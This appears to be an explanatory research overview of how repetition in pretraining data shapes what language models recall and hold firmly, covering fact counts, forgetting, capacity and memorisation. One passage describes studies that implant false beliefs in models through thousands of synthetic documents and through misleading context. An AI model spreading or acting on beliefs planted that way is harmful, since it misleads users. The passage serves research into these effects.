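# How repetition in pretraining data affects what a language model treats as settled

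## What it means for a claim to be repeated and to be settled

Large language models are programs that generate text, and most of what they can report about the world comes from the text their developers train them on, which includes trillions of words of web pages, books, code and other writing. A few claims, such as that Paris is the capital of France, appear in that text very often. Most appear only a handful of times, and many only once. Some of the claims that appear very often are false. Researchers who study this unevenness want to know which facts a model can recall, how confident it is in them, which answer it gives when its sources disagree, and how hard it is to change the model's answer about a much-repeated claim after training.

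A related finding in psychology is the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, whether or not it is true. *CogBias* (2026), a study of human-style biases in language models, cites a meta-analysis that puts the effect at half a standard deviation, and other work in which it persists even for statements people know to be false. It also draws a parallel with models that give confident wrong answers after seeing an error often in training. The parallel is loose, because the usual explanation in people is that they find a familiar statement easier to process and mistake that ease for truth. The effect in a language model can be explained without such a mistake, since how often a statement appears in the training data directly affects what the model learns.

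### How repetition reaches the weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to lower a quantity called the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

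Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $T$ is the number of tokens in the training text, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the model gave "Canberra" (treated as one token) a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. With a probability of 0.9, it would add only 0.11. After each batch, the training program uses the gradient to find the direction in which a small change to every weight would lower the loss on that batch, then makes the change.

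The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true or who wrote it, and a passage that occurs a thousand times contributes a thousand sets of terms. As a result, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), the expected gradient from a fact is proportional to the fact's frequency in the corpus, so rare facts produce sparse, noisy updates that later text often overwrites. This proportionality holds at a given moment in training but not over the whole run. Once the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99, another copy of the sentence has almost nothing left to correct, so the ten-thousandth copy changes the model far less than the tenth did.

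*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports a small experiment on how uneven repetition affects a model's preferences. The researchers invented 50 pairs of people, with made-up awards and institutions, and further trained existing models on sentences about them. They reloaded the same starting model each time and changed only how lopsided the exposure was within each pair. In all nine runs, more lopsided exposure moved the model's preference towards the candidate it had seen more, but the average effect was about ten times larger for a Ministral model (a slope of 0.531) than for a Llama model (0.054).

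Developers train a language model in three stages of very different sizes. The report on *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a typical sequence. Pretraining, which supplies most of the model's knowledge, trains it to predict the next token, using 15 trillion tokens for the largest model and about 22 trillion for four of the others. Midtraining continues with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text, weighted towards long documents, reasoning, code and instructions. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant by training it on demonstrations of good answers and rewarding it for completing tasks. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the open model family Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining,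 150 billion in midtraining and 45 billion in post-training. Pretraining accounts for about 97% of Olmo 3's training text, so almost all of a model's exposure to an ordinary fact of geography will come from that stage.

### Five kinds of repetition

Claim frequency is the number of passages in the training data that assert a given claim, in any wording. It combines passages that otherwise have little in common.

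Suppose an encyclopedia article contains the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia". Fifty websites republish the article word for word, producing duplicates. Another site republishes it with a new date at the top and one spelling changed, which makes a near-copy. A travel blogger reads the article and writes "Australia is governed from Canberra". This is a paraphrase, which restates the claim in new words without adding evidence for it. A retired clerk who helped parliament move from Melbourne to Canberra in 1927 describes the move in a memoir. The memoir is an independent report, since the clerk would have written it whatever the encyclopedia had printed. Finally, the developers may make a second pass over the whole corpus, which trains the model on every passage again without adding any text to the corpus.

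The web contains many exact copies. When preparing the corpus for *K2-V2* (2025), an earlier model from the K2 group, the developers deleted about 17% of the documents as exact duplicates, then searched the remaining 40 billion for near-copies. Many of the near-copies they found differed only in formatting, which hardly matters for a model. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes counting a passage as training data if any training passage of the same length lies within a set distance of it, because the model was trained on the content either way. Whether a passage counts as a near-copy or a different text therefore depends on the distance chosen.

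Such filters miss paraphrases. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that even heavily deduplicated corpora contain reworded templates and pages with essentially the same content. The paper adds that developers have used up the high-quality public text, so training on it more than once is becoming normal. Developers also generate paraphrases themselves. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens for *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, and this synthetic text includes rewrites.

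A paraphrase and an independent report can look exactly alike. They differ in how they were produced, which the training loss does not measure. Something similar can happen with text in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that repeating information from less credible sources can reverse a model's preference for more credible ones.

Counting claims is harder than counting words, so many studies instead measure co-occurrence, the number of passages in which two names appear together. But "Sydney" and "Australia" appear together in many passages that have nothing to do with capitals. The project page for *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* describes a hypothetical model that names Toronto as the capital of Canada because Toronto is the city that appears most often with the word "Canada". Repetition would have caused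 that error even if none of the repeated text said that Toronto was the capital.

### When a claim counts as settled

A claim is settled if a model asserts it with high confidence across different wordings, and continues to do so when it is given contrary text or trained further. A claim can pass some of these four tests and fail others. The capital of Australia is a good example because Sydney is an easy mistake to make.

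Recall is the easiest to check, by asking for Australia's capital in several ways and seeing whether the model answers "Canberra". It is also the least informative, because a model can give the right name and get most of the related geography wrong. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) prints an answer from a very small Qwen model, with half a billion weights, after additional training. The model correctly names Canberra but calls it the largest city in Australia, puts it on the northern coast and gives it more than 3 million people. Canberra is inland, in the southeast, and has about half a million.

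Confidence is how much probability the model gives its answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model that gives Canberra 0.55 and Sydney 0.40 will answer "Canberra" every time if it always picks the most likely token, just like a model that gives Canberra 0.99. Researchers can measure confidence by reading the probabilities directly, asking the model for a percentage, or sampling many answers and counting how often they agree.

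The contrary-text test puts a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney. The capital of Australia is", and checks how the model continues. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, ran prompts of this form (their example puts Rome in France) on models they had trained on Wikipedia. Facts whose subject and answer had often appeared together in training were harder to overturn. But even high-confidence answers can be overturned. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a 30-billion-weight Qwen model answered correctly in 30 samples out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Some of that fall may be compliance, since a model that outputs "Sydney" after reading "Sydney" may only be continuing the text in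 its prompt, and could well return to "Canberra" in the next conversation.

The fourth test changes the model's weights by training it on thousands of generated articles in which Sydney is the capital, then repeating the question with a clean prompt. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with other falsehoods, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. They used 40,000 synthetic documents per falsehood, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried to instil the same falsehoods with the most persuasive system prompt they could find (a system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation). Models given the prompt used the false claim but often abandoned it when a second model argued against it, so they evidently still had the original knowledge. Models trained on the documents mostly kept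 the falsehood and defended it, so training can displace a true claim that survives a persuasive prompt.

Models adopted blatant falsehoods less well, and the results could be inconsistent. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, one model used that law to solve physics problems but marked it as false when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a passage. Whether the inverse square law was still settled for that model depends on which task is used to judge it.

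### "Belief" in a thin sense

In the thin sense used here, a model believes a claim, such as that Canberra is Australia's capital, if its answers across many prompts are roughly those one would predict by supposing that it does. The philosopher Schwitzgebel defends a similar view of belief in general in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. In his view, whether someone believes something depends on their actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, not on deep architecture. The thin sense leaves out conscious experience as well, and it leaves open whether a model understands or feels anything.

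Whether even this much is true of a given model has to be tested. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put 16 questions and decisions to a range of models about each of 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. From some of a model's answers they inferred a single degree of belief per case, and used it to predict the remaining answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put the held-out answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. The word "belief" is therefore fairly safe for a strong model, but doubtful for something like the small Qwen model that placed Canberra on the coast.

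Some philosophers, such as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look beyond behaviour for a representation inside the model that meets standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Such evidence can strengthen the case that a model treats a claim as settled, but the four behavioural tests do not require it.

### Disproportionate to what?

Entrenchment is how strongly a claim the model already holds resists contrary context, editing or further training. The central question is whether repeating a claim more often in the training data, without adding evidence for it, makes the model hold it more firmly than it should. The baseline for how firmly the model should hold a claim could be the claim's share of the data, the evidence for it, or its truth.

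The loss itself supplies the first. Consider a prompt that the training data complete in several ways. On average, training raises the score of each possible answer in proportion to

$$q - p$$

where $q$ is the answer's share of the data and $p$ the probability the model currently gives it. The push stops when the two are equal. A model that fitted its data perfectly would therefore give each answer a probability equal to its share, which is known as frequency matching; how closely real models approach it is a matter for experiment. Share also differs from raw count. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that among facts with similar counts, models were more accurate where the right answer made up a larger part of what the data contained about the subject.

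An invented example shows how far the baselines can differ. A thousand training passages give the year a bridge opened. Of these, 900 give 1931, all taken from a single guidebook. The other 100 give 1932 and come from four diaries whose writers never met. After training, the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.9.

By share, that is exactly proportionate. To judge it by the evidence, suppose that each of the five original sources is right 80% of the time, that no other year is in the running, and that neither year is favoured at the outset. The guidebook then multiplies the odds for 1931 by 4, and each diary divides them by 4:

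$$4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{64}$$

That is a probability of about 1.5%, so the model is far too confident at 0.9 because of the 899 surplus copies. But suppose the town's records turn up and show that the bridge did open in 1931, so the guidebook was right and all four diarists were wrong. Then 0.9 was slightly too low when measured against the truth.

Evidence is the most important baseline for judging whether repetition misleads models. A model can match the shares perfectly and still reproduce every distortion that copying introduced. Truth is easy to score on quiz questions, but scoring by truth rewards answers that are right by luck and doesn't help where nobody knows the answer. The evidence baseline is laborious because someone has to trace where the passages came from, which is seldom practical outside corpora that researchers wrote themselves.

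Exceeding a baseline does not show that repetition was the cause, either. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models prompts such as "Name a tree" in 96 categories. On average, the most popular answer made up 63% of the replies. It would have made up 12% if words had been drawn in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text. Yet the most popular answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories, so something other than frequency usually determined which answer was most popular. Models answered "carrot" far more often than "potato", for example, although "potato" is the more common word. In the open models whose intermediate versions Parikh could examine, the largest single step towards the shared answers came in post-training, when developers trained the models on demonstrations. The prompts asked for free choices rather than facts, so the results are weak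 evidence of how models handle factual claims.

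## How often a fact must appear before a model recalls it

Questions with a right answer test the effect of frequency more cleanly than free choices such as naming a tree. Researchers can count the training passages that state the answer and check whether the model gets it right. Models generally do better on facts that appear more often, but no fixed number of appearances is enough for recall. About 20 were enough in some experiments, while 3,000 were too few in others. The number depends mainly on how large the model is and how much other text its weights must also encode.

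### Counting a fact

To count how often a fact appears, researchers usually start with entity linking, in which a program matches each name in a text to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" both lead to the same poet. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did this for 2.1 terabytes of text from five training corpora. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. Such counts overstate how many documents state the fact. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 trivia questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were no help. A count of 1,000 may therefore include only about 330 documents that state the fact.

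A simpler method, n-gram search, looks for an exact string of words in an index of the corpus. It can return the wrong passages for a name, since "Buffalo" may be a city, a football team or an animal, and it misses passages that refer only to "the team". Gottesman and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 entities in Wikipedia by measuring precision, the share of returned passages that were about the right entity. As they took more results per entity, precision fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search for the main name alone and to 27% for a search that also accepted nicknames. It stayed above 97% for their own index, which combines hyperlinks, entity linking and a program that works out what words like "he" and "the team" refer to.

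When developers keep the training data secret, researchers use popularity instead of counts. A common choice is PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that Mallen and colleagues built from the Wikidata database and published with *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023). Each question comes with the monthly page views of the matching Wikipedia articles. Page views measure how many people look something up, which is only loosely related to how many passages state it. Gottesman and colleagues found that page views predicted recall less well than co-occurrence counts did. A count from an open corpus may be a better substitute. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the same trivia questions by document count in each of their five corpora, and the rankings were nearly the same (correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

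Most of these methods overcount how often a fact appears, so thresholds from natural text are probably too high. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests overcounting as one reason why studies of natural text report much slower learning than studies that insert invented facts a known number of times.

### More documents, more right answers

In the founding study, Kandpal and colleagues counted how many pretraining documents were relevant to each trivia question. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, was right 25% of the time on questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of the time on questions with about 10,000. Every other model they tested showed the same pattern.

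The difficulty of the questions doesn't seem to explain why models miss rare facts. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did models when the prompt included the right Wikipedia paragraph. Among facts whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither the number of documents that mentioned only the subject nor the number that mentioned only the answer predicted accuracy.

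To test whether the documents caused the right answers, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a corpus of web pages. They picked 100 trivia questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every relevant document for those questions, and trained a new model on the remaining 70% or so of the corpus. The new model did much worse than the original on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, and about as badly on those that had had few. This is good evidence that models get their answers from these documents. It is weaker evidence of how many documents a model needs, because the experiment removed all of them at once, along with any other information they contained about the people and places involved.

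Two other projects reached related conclusions at about the same time. According to Kandpal and colleagues, Elazar and colleagues (2022) used causal inference, a set of statistical methods for separating causes from correlations, to test how much models rely on rules of thumb, such as answering with a name that often appears near the subject. Mallen and colleagues got the same result as Kandpal and colleagues using page views instead of document counts. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted only verified documents in the training data of nanochat, a small open model. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with 51 or more such documents as on questions with 1 to 5.

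### What one exposure does

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model learns individual facts. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and resumed pretraining on its own data, adding passages about invented subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps (a step is one update of the weights, here from about 4 million tokens). After every step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the right ending of sentences about these subjects.

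Each exposure raised the probability sharply, and then the gain faded as the model trained on other text. If $R(t)$ is the share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after its peak, the fading roughly followed

$$R(t_2) \approx R(t_1) - a\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

For exact copies shown to a seven-billion-parameter model already trained on 500 billion tokens, $a$ was about 0.25. The model therefore lost about a quarter of the gain between the 10th and 100th steps, and another quarter between the 100th and 1,000th. The gain from reworded passages generally faded more slowly.

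If a fact reappears before the model has lost all it gained from the last exposure, the next exposure adds to what is left, and eventually the right answer becomes the most probable one. When the gap is too long, the model starts from nothing each time, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows gains to build up the learnability threshold. They estimated from their curves that the seven-billion-weight model would lose a gain completely after between 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the kind of passage and the stage of training. If the threshold were 100 billion tokens, a training run of 15 trillion tokens would have to include the fact at least 150 times, evenly spread.

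That figure is rough because the researchers observed the fading over only about 6 billion tokens and extrapolated the rest, and because they measured probabilities rather than the model's answers. The threshold also depends on batch size. With batches one-sixteenth the size, the estimates fell to between 2 and 9 billion tokens, so a fact would have to reappear dozens of times more often. Each exposure raised the probability more in the seven-billion-weight model than in the one-billion-weight model. Versions of the model that had already trained on more text gained no more from a new fact.

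Repeated exposures to a fact bring diminishing returns. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* reports that when models with 360 million weights were trained from scratch on text that included invented facts, their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Going from 10 exposures to 20 would therefore help about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

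### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts fit into a model of a given size. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people and trained models with between 1 million and 500 million weights on nothing else. A computer drew each person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random, so the amount of information in one biography follows from the number of options:

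$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

Models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per weight when each appeared 100 times. At those rates, a model with 100 million weights would hold about 200 million bits after 1,000 exposures, enough for the biographies of 4.2 million people (leaving out their names, which take a few more bits each). After 100 exposures, it would hold about 100 million bits, enough for 2.1 million people. Storing twice as many people would therefore require training on 4.2 billion biographies instead of 210 million, counting repeats, which is twenty times as many.

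At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Many models are far larger, so lack of room alone can't explain why they miss rare facts.

How often a fact must appear also depends on the other text in the training data. In a further experiment, the useful biographies made up only an eighth of the training text. The rest was filler drawn from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in training. With 100 exposures per useful fact, the model stored about 20 times less of the useful information than it had without the filler. With 1,000 exposures, it still stored 1.3 times less than it had from 100 exposures without filler. The loss disappeared when the filler described the same 1,000 people over and over. Repeating "da Vinci painted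 the Mona Lisa" in many different wordings may therefore do little harm to a model's memory for other facts, while many unrelated details seen once do a great deal. Putting a special marker in front of every useful biography, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia, cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

### When 3,000 exposures are too few

The lowest counts come from models trained only on facts. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024) used bare statements of the form subject, relation, object, each of which appeared once per pass through the data. Errors came close to their minimum after 20 or more passes, although the largest model still got about 5% of the facts in its training data wrong.

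A model can need to see a fact far more often when the fact is mixed with ordinary text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) combined invented biographies with educational web pages and varied the share of biographies. A model with 70 million weights learned almost nothing when that share was 25% or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million weights and four times as many people to learn, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30%, then reached 80% at a share of 40%. Longer training did not help at the smaller shares. At 20%, the smaller model's accuracy was still near zero after it had trained for 16 times as long and read each biography about 3,000 times.

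They explain this as a problem of allocation. Suppose that the loss on web text falls with the model's capacity $M$ as $A M^{-\alpha}$, where $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. One more unit of capacity spent on web text then lowers the loss by $\alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A unit spent on storing a fact lowers it by about $f$, the share of the training text that depends on that fact. When biographies are a small part of the mix, an ideal model of limited size would therefore store the fact only if

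$$f > \alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

This condition does not depend on the number of exposures. However long training lasts, capacity is better used on the web text than on a fact that stays below the threshold share. But the threshold falls quickly as models grow. In a test with facts of many different frequencies, it was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28, so a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

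Deleting facts from the training data can therefore increase how many a model learns. The larger model had near-zero accuracy on facts about 1.28 million people. When Gu and colleagues removed 44% of those people and used the freed space to repeat the rest more often, accuracy rose to about 40%. When they removed only 37.5%, accuracy was still near zero.

These models are very small by current standards, and all the biographies were alike, so every fact crossed the threshold at once. Real text contains facts of every frequency, so the jump would be less sharp. But when the researchers tested three families of ordinary models on PopQA, the popularity a fact needed to be recalled fell steadily as model size increased, as the theory predicts. Chang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion based on forgetting rather than capacity, and both explanations may be right. Under either one, how densely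 a fact occurs in the training text matters more than its total count.

### What frequency leaves unexplained

Even an accurate count of how often a fact appears predicts only on average whether a model will learn it. Gottesman and colleagues labelled every mention of a person, place or thing in the Wikipedia text they trained their models on, and tested the billion-parameter model on PopQA every 20,000 steps. The model learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but also forgot them more often. Between two tests, it gained 8% of the facts that had appeared only 1 to 10 times and lost 5.2% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times. Some of these changes may reflect only small shifts in probability, since an answer can flip when two candidates are almost equally likely.

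The model also learned most of its facts about countries at a different point in training from most of its facts about religions. Among facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, the ones it got right had more often appeared with both names spelled out, rather than replaced by words like "he" or "the 47th president". This link with wording is only a correlation, and nobody has yet tested it by rewriting the passages.

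Language models seem to learn new facts more easily when the subject is familiar, but not to retain them better. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued pretraining existing models on documents with updated facts. How often the subject had appeared in the original training data was the best predictor of whether a model ever learned an update. But models typically learned updates about frequent subjects in the early passes and later lost them. In one run of 100 passes over the same documents, a one-billion-parameter Llama model recalled the most facts after 3 to 5 passes. Its recall then collapsed, even though it never got worse at predicting the documents. A low loss on a text is therefore poor evidence that a model can recall the facts in it.

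### Stored but hard to retrieve

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have the right answer in its weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that recall is the main bottleneck. It separates facts a model never stored from facts it stored but cannot produce, and also identifies facts a model produces only after writing out some reasoning. *The Future of Facts* (2026) similarly distinguishes recognising a fact from recalling it, and finds that the two abilities emerge at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes.

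Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, showed how much a model can gain from better retrieval alone. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended only on whether a short answer was correct, and the prompt forbade any reasoning beforehand. The researchers also removed every test question about a fact that had come up in training, so the models couldn't simply have learned the test answers. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average, relative to where it started. For Qwen2.5 models on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the gains were as follows:

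| Model size (weights) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 21.4% | 34.1% |
| 14 billion | 25.2% | 41.9% |
| 32 billion | 27.9% | 42.1% |
| 72 billion | 34.6% | 49.6% |

The smallest model after this training did almost as well as one ten times its size before it.

To find out where the new answers came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from the original models. Among questions the models had first got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples, but only 6 to 13% of those with none. With 256 attempts per question, the original models could produce most of the answers that the trained models gave on the first try. Some of these will have been lucky guesses, since 256 guesses at a country or a decade will often include the right one. The models may also have learned what sort of answer the questions call for.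 But they also improved on other sets of questions, and a second model judged answers by their meaning rather than their exact wording, so a change of format is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

This fits the view that each exposure raises a fact's probability a little. A fact that has appeared a few dozen times may have a probability of 5% while a wrong answer has 20%, and a test that checks only the top answer would record the fact as unknown. Such tests therefore overstate how many exposures a model needs to store something. However, the method did not meaningfully improve scores on SimpleQA, a set of questions chosen to be difficult. The models started at 4 to 5% and too rarely produced a right answer to reward.

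### What larger models have changed

Kandpal and colleagues were pessimistic about relying on larger models to recall rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. If this trend continued, a model would need more than $10^{18}$ weights to match human accuracy, several million times as many as the largest BLOOM.

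This steady line is compatible with the sharp thresholds that Gu and colleagues found. If facts are spread fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude of frequency, each tenfold increase in model size lowers the threshold by the same factor and lets the model recall a similar number of new facts. This would also explain why growth from any given size helps with some facts and not others. In Gottesman and colleagues' models, an increase from 170 million to a billion weights improved recall of facts that appeared in 100 or more passages but did little for rarer facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) has since combined model size and topic frequency in a single formula that predicts recall.

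Newer models recall rare facts better but still miss most of them. On PopQA, whose questions are mostly about obscure subjects, Gottesman and colleagues measured 13.9% for the billion-weight version of OLMo 2. Yang and colleagues measured 21.1% for the seven-billion-weight version, and 27.5% after reinforcement learning. The two teams worded and scored the questions differently, so the comparison is approximate. The extrapolation to $10^{18}$ weights now looks too pessimistic, because it was based only on increasing size. Reinforcement learning raised the smallest Qwen model's score on Natural Questions by about as much as a tenfold increase in size had.

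Developers can also supply relevant text in the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues added three paragraphs from a Wikipedia search to each prompt, which raised accuracy at every frequency, most of all for rare facts. *NanoKnow* found that supporting text weakens the effect of pretraining frequency but doesn't remove it. Even with that text in the prompt, nanochat did better on questions whose answers appeared often in its training data.

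## Copies, paraphrases and memorised text

A fact can appear a thousand times in the training data as one sentence copied a thousand times or as a thousand different sentences. Copies teach a model to reproduce the sentence, but a model that recites it perfectly can still fail a simple question about it. Different wordings, and especially different contexts, make the claim easier for the model to retrieve. In larger models, however, passages with the same meaning but different wording begin to affect the weights somewhat as copies do.

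### Reciting a string

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe a widely used test of recitation. A string is extractable if a model that always picks the most likely next token reproduces it exactly when given the text that preceded it in the training data. They applied the test to GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion weights and a public training corpus. They took about 500,000 passages from the corpus, gave the models all but the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) of each, and checked whether the models produced the missing tokens.

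The share of extractable passages rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, from 2 copies to 900. A model ten times as large reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. The largest model completed 33% of passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450, so a short prompt can miss much of what a model has memorised. Most of the passages were hard to guess. A GPT-2 model trained on other data completed only 6% of them, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

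Text that websites copy hundreds of times may also be simpler than other text, so this correlation doesn't isolate the effect of copying. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) isolated it in *Hubble* by randomly choosing which passages to insert into the pretraining data and whether to insert them 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Much as with facts, memorisation depended on how frequent a passage was relative to the size of the corpus. A model trained on 100 billion tokens memorised a passage better than one trained on 500 billion tokens with the same number of copies. Models could also forget passages that stopped appearing partway through training.

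Near-copies of a passage also contribute to memorisation. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, continued the pretraining of four small models on text that included planted 100-token passages and altered versions of them. They then measured how well a statistical test could identify the planted passages from a model's probabilities, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. A version with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced was equivalent to 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, the figure was 0.13 to 0.19.

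For memorisation, a paraphrase written by another language model was equivalent to only 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, with higher values for paraphrases that kept more of the original words. A passage with 15 tokens swapped for random ones was equivalent to 0.43 of a copy, even though the swaps garble its meaning. Memorisation of a string evidently depends mostly on shared tokens. But the test measures only memory of the original string, so a paraphrase could teach a model the claim perfectly and still score low.

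Near-copies are also very common. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a public corpus whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. They estimated that a passage with 1,000 exact copies also had about 4,000 near-copies, each similar enough to count as at least 0.6 of an exact copy. Many come from templated text, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few details.

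### Why a model can recite a fact and not answer with it

Models can learn a fact from a passage without memorising the passage. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about facts that appear in a model's training data only inside documents, provides many cases where a model learned the fact but couldn't reproduce the text. Allen-Zhu and Li demonstrated the reverse, where a model can reproduce a text but hasn't learned the fact in it, in a study that preceded their work on storage capacity.

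They again used biographies of invented people, one for each of 100,000. Each biography gave six facts in six sentences, always in the same order. After pretraining a model on the biographies, they trained it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the same kinds of question about the other half. The model had memorised the biographies almost word for word, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times also failed.

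The researchers then varied the biographies and repeated the experiment:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One wording, one fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, one fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them, even though it left each sentence unchanged. When the order is fixed, the text before an invented woman's employer always includes her name, birth date, birth city, university and degree subject. The model can lower its loss by linking the employer to all of that text, and nothing in training pushes it to link the employer to her name alone. But a question about which company she worked for gives only her name. When the order varies, the other facts may come before or after the employer, so her name is the only reliable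 clue.

Allen-Zhu and Li checked this explanation with probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from the model's internal state at a chosen point in the text. In the model trained on one fixed biography per person, a probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before it, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In the model trained on reworded and shuffled biographies, the probe almost always identified the employer correctly, even before any of the six facts had appeared. The explanation also fits the exception in the first model, which answered 33% of questions about birth dates correctly, because birth dates always came directly after the name.

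Training on varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about people who had only one biography. A model may therefore learn a way of storing facts from well-documented subjects and apply it to obscure ones.

A second obstacle is the way a prompt asks for the fact. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model on the capitals of invented countries. In the first stage, one copy learned a set of capitals only from statements ("The capital of A is B"), while the other learned them from statements, questions, commands, dialogue and labelled entries. Both then learned a new set of capitals from statements alone, and both could complete those statements more than 99% of the time. But when the prompt was a list item ("- Capital of X:"), a format absent from both copies' training, the first copy produced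 the right capital 0.0% of the time and the second 97.7%.

The first model still scored zero after training for four times as long on the new capitals. It had stored them, though. When the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that a statement produces, it gave the right capital 96.3% of the time. Practice with forms of request helped even when the facts used for practice were false. A model that had first learned labelled entries with the wrong capitals later answered 64% of the list prompts about the new countries correctly. Paraphrasing the statements helped much less than varying the forms of request. The model answered 38.1% of list prompts correctly when varied forms of request made up 5% of its training, but 0.3% when paraphrased statements replaced them.

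These two obstacles explain different failures. Jang and colleagues' statements put the country's name right before the answer, so their model had learned the right link but lacked practice with the request. Allen-Zhu and Li's model had practised extensively on questions about the other half of the people, but it had linked each fact to the wrong text. Post-training includes many questions, so it probably removes most of the lack of practice for ordinary requests. It doesn't reliably correct wrong links, which form when the model first stores the fact.

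*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested models on newly written questions about facts they had just learned. Repeating the same sentence in training left a large gap in accuracy. Training on restatements, questions and implications narrowed the gap to 3 or 4 points.

### Explanations and paraphrases

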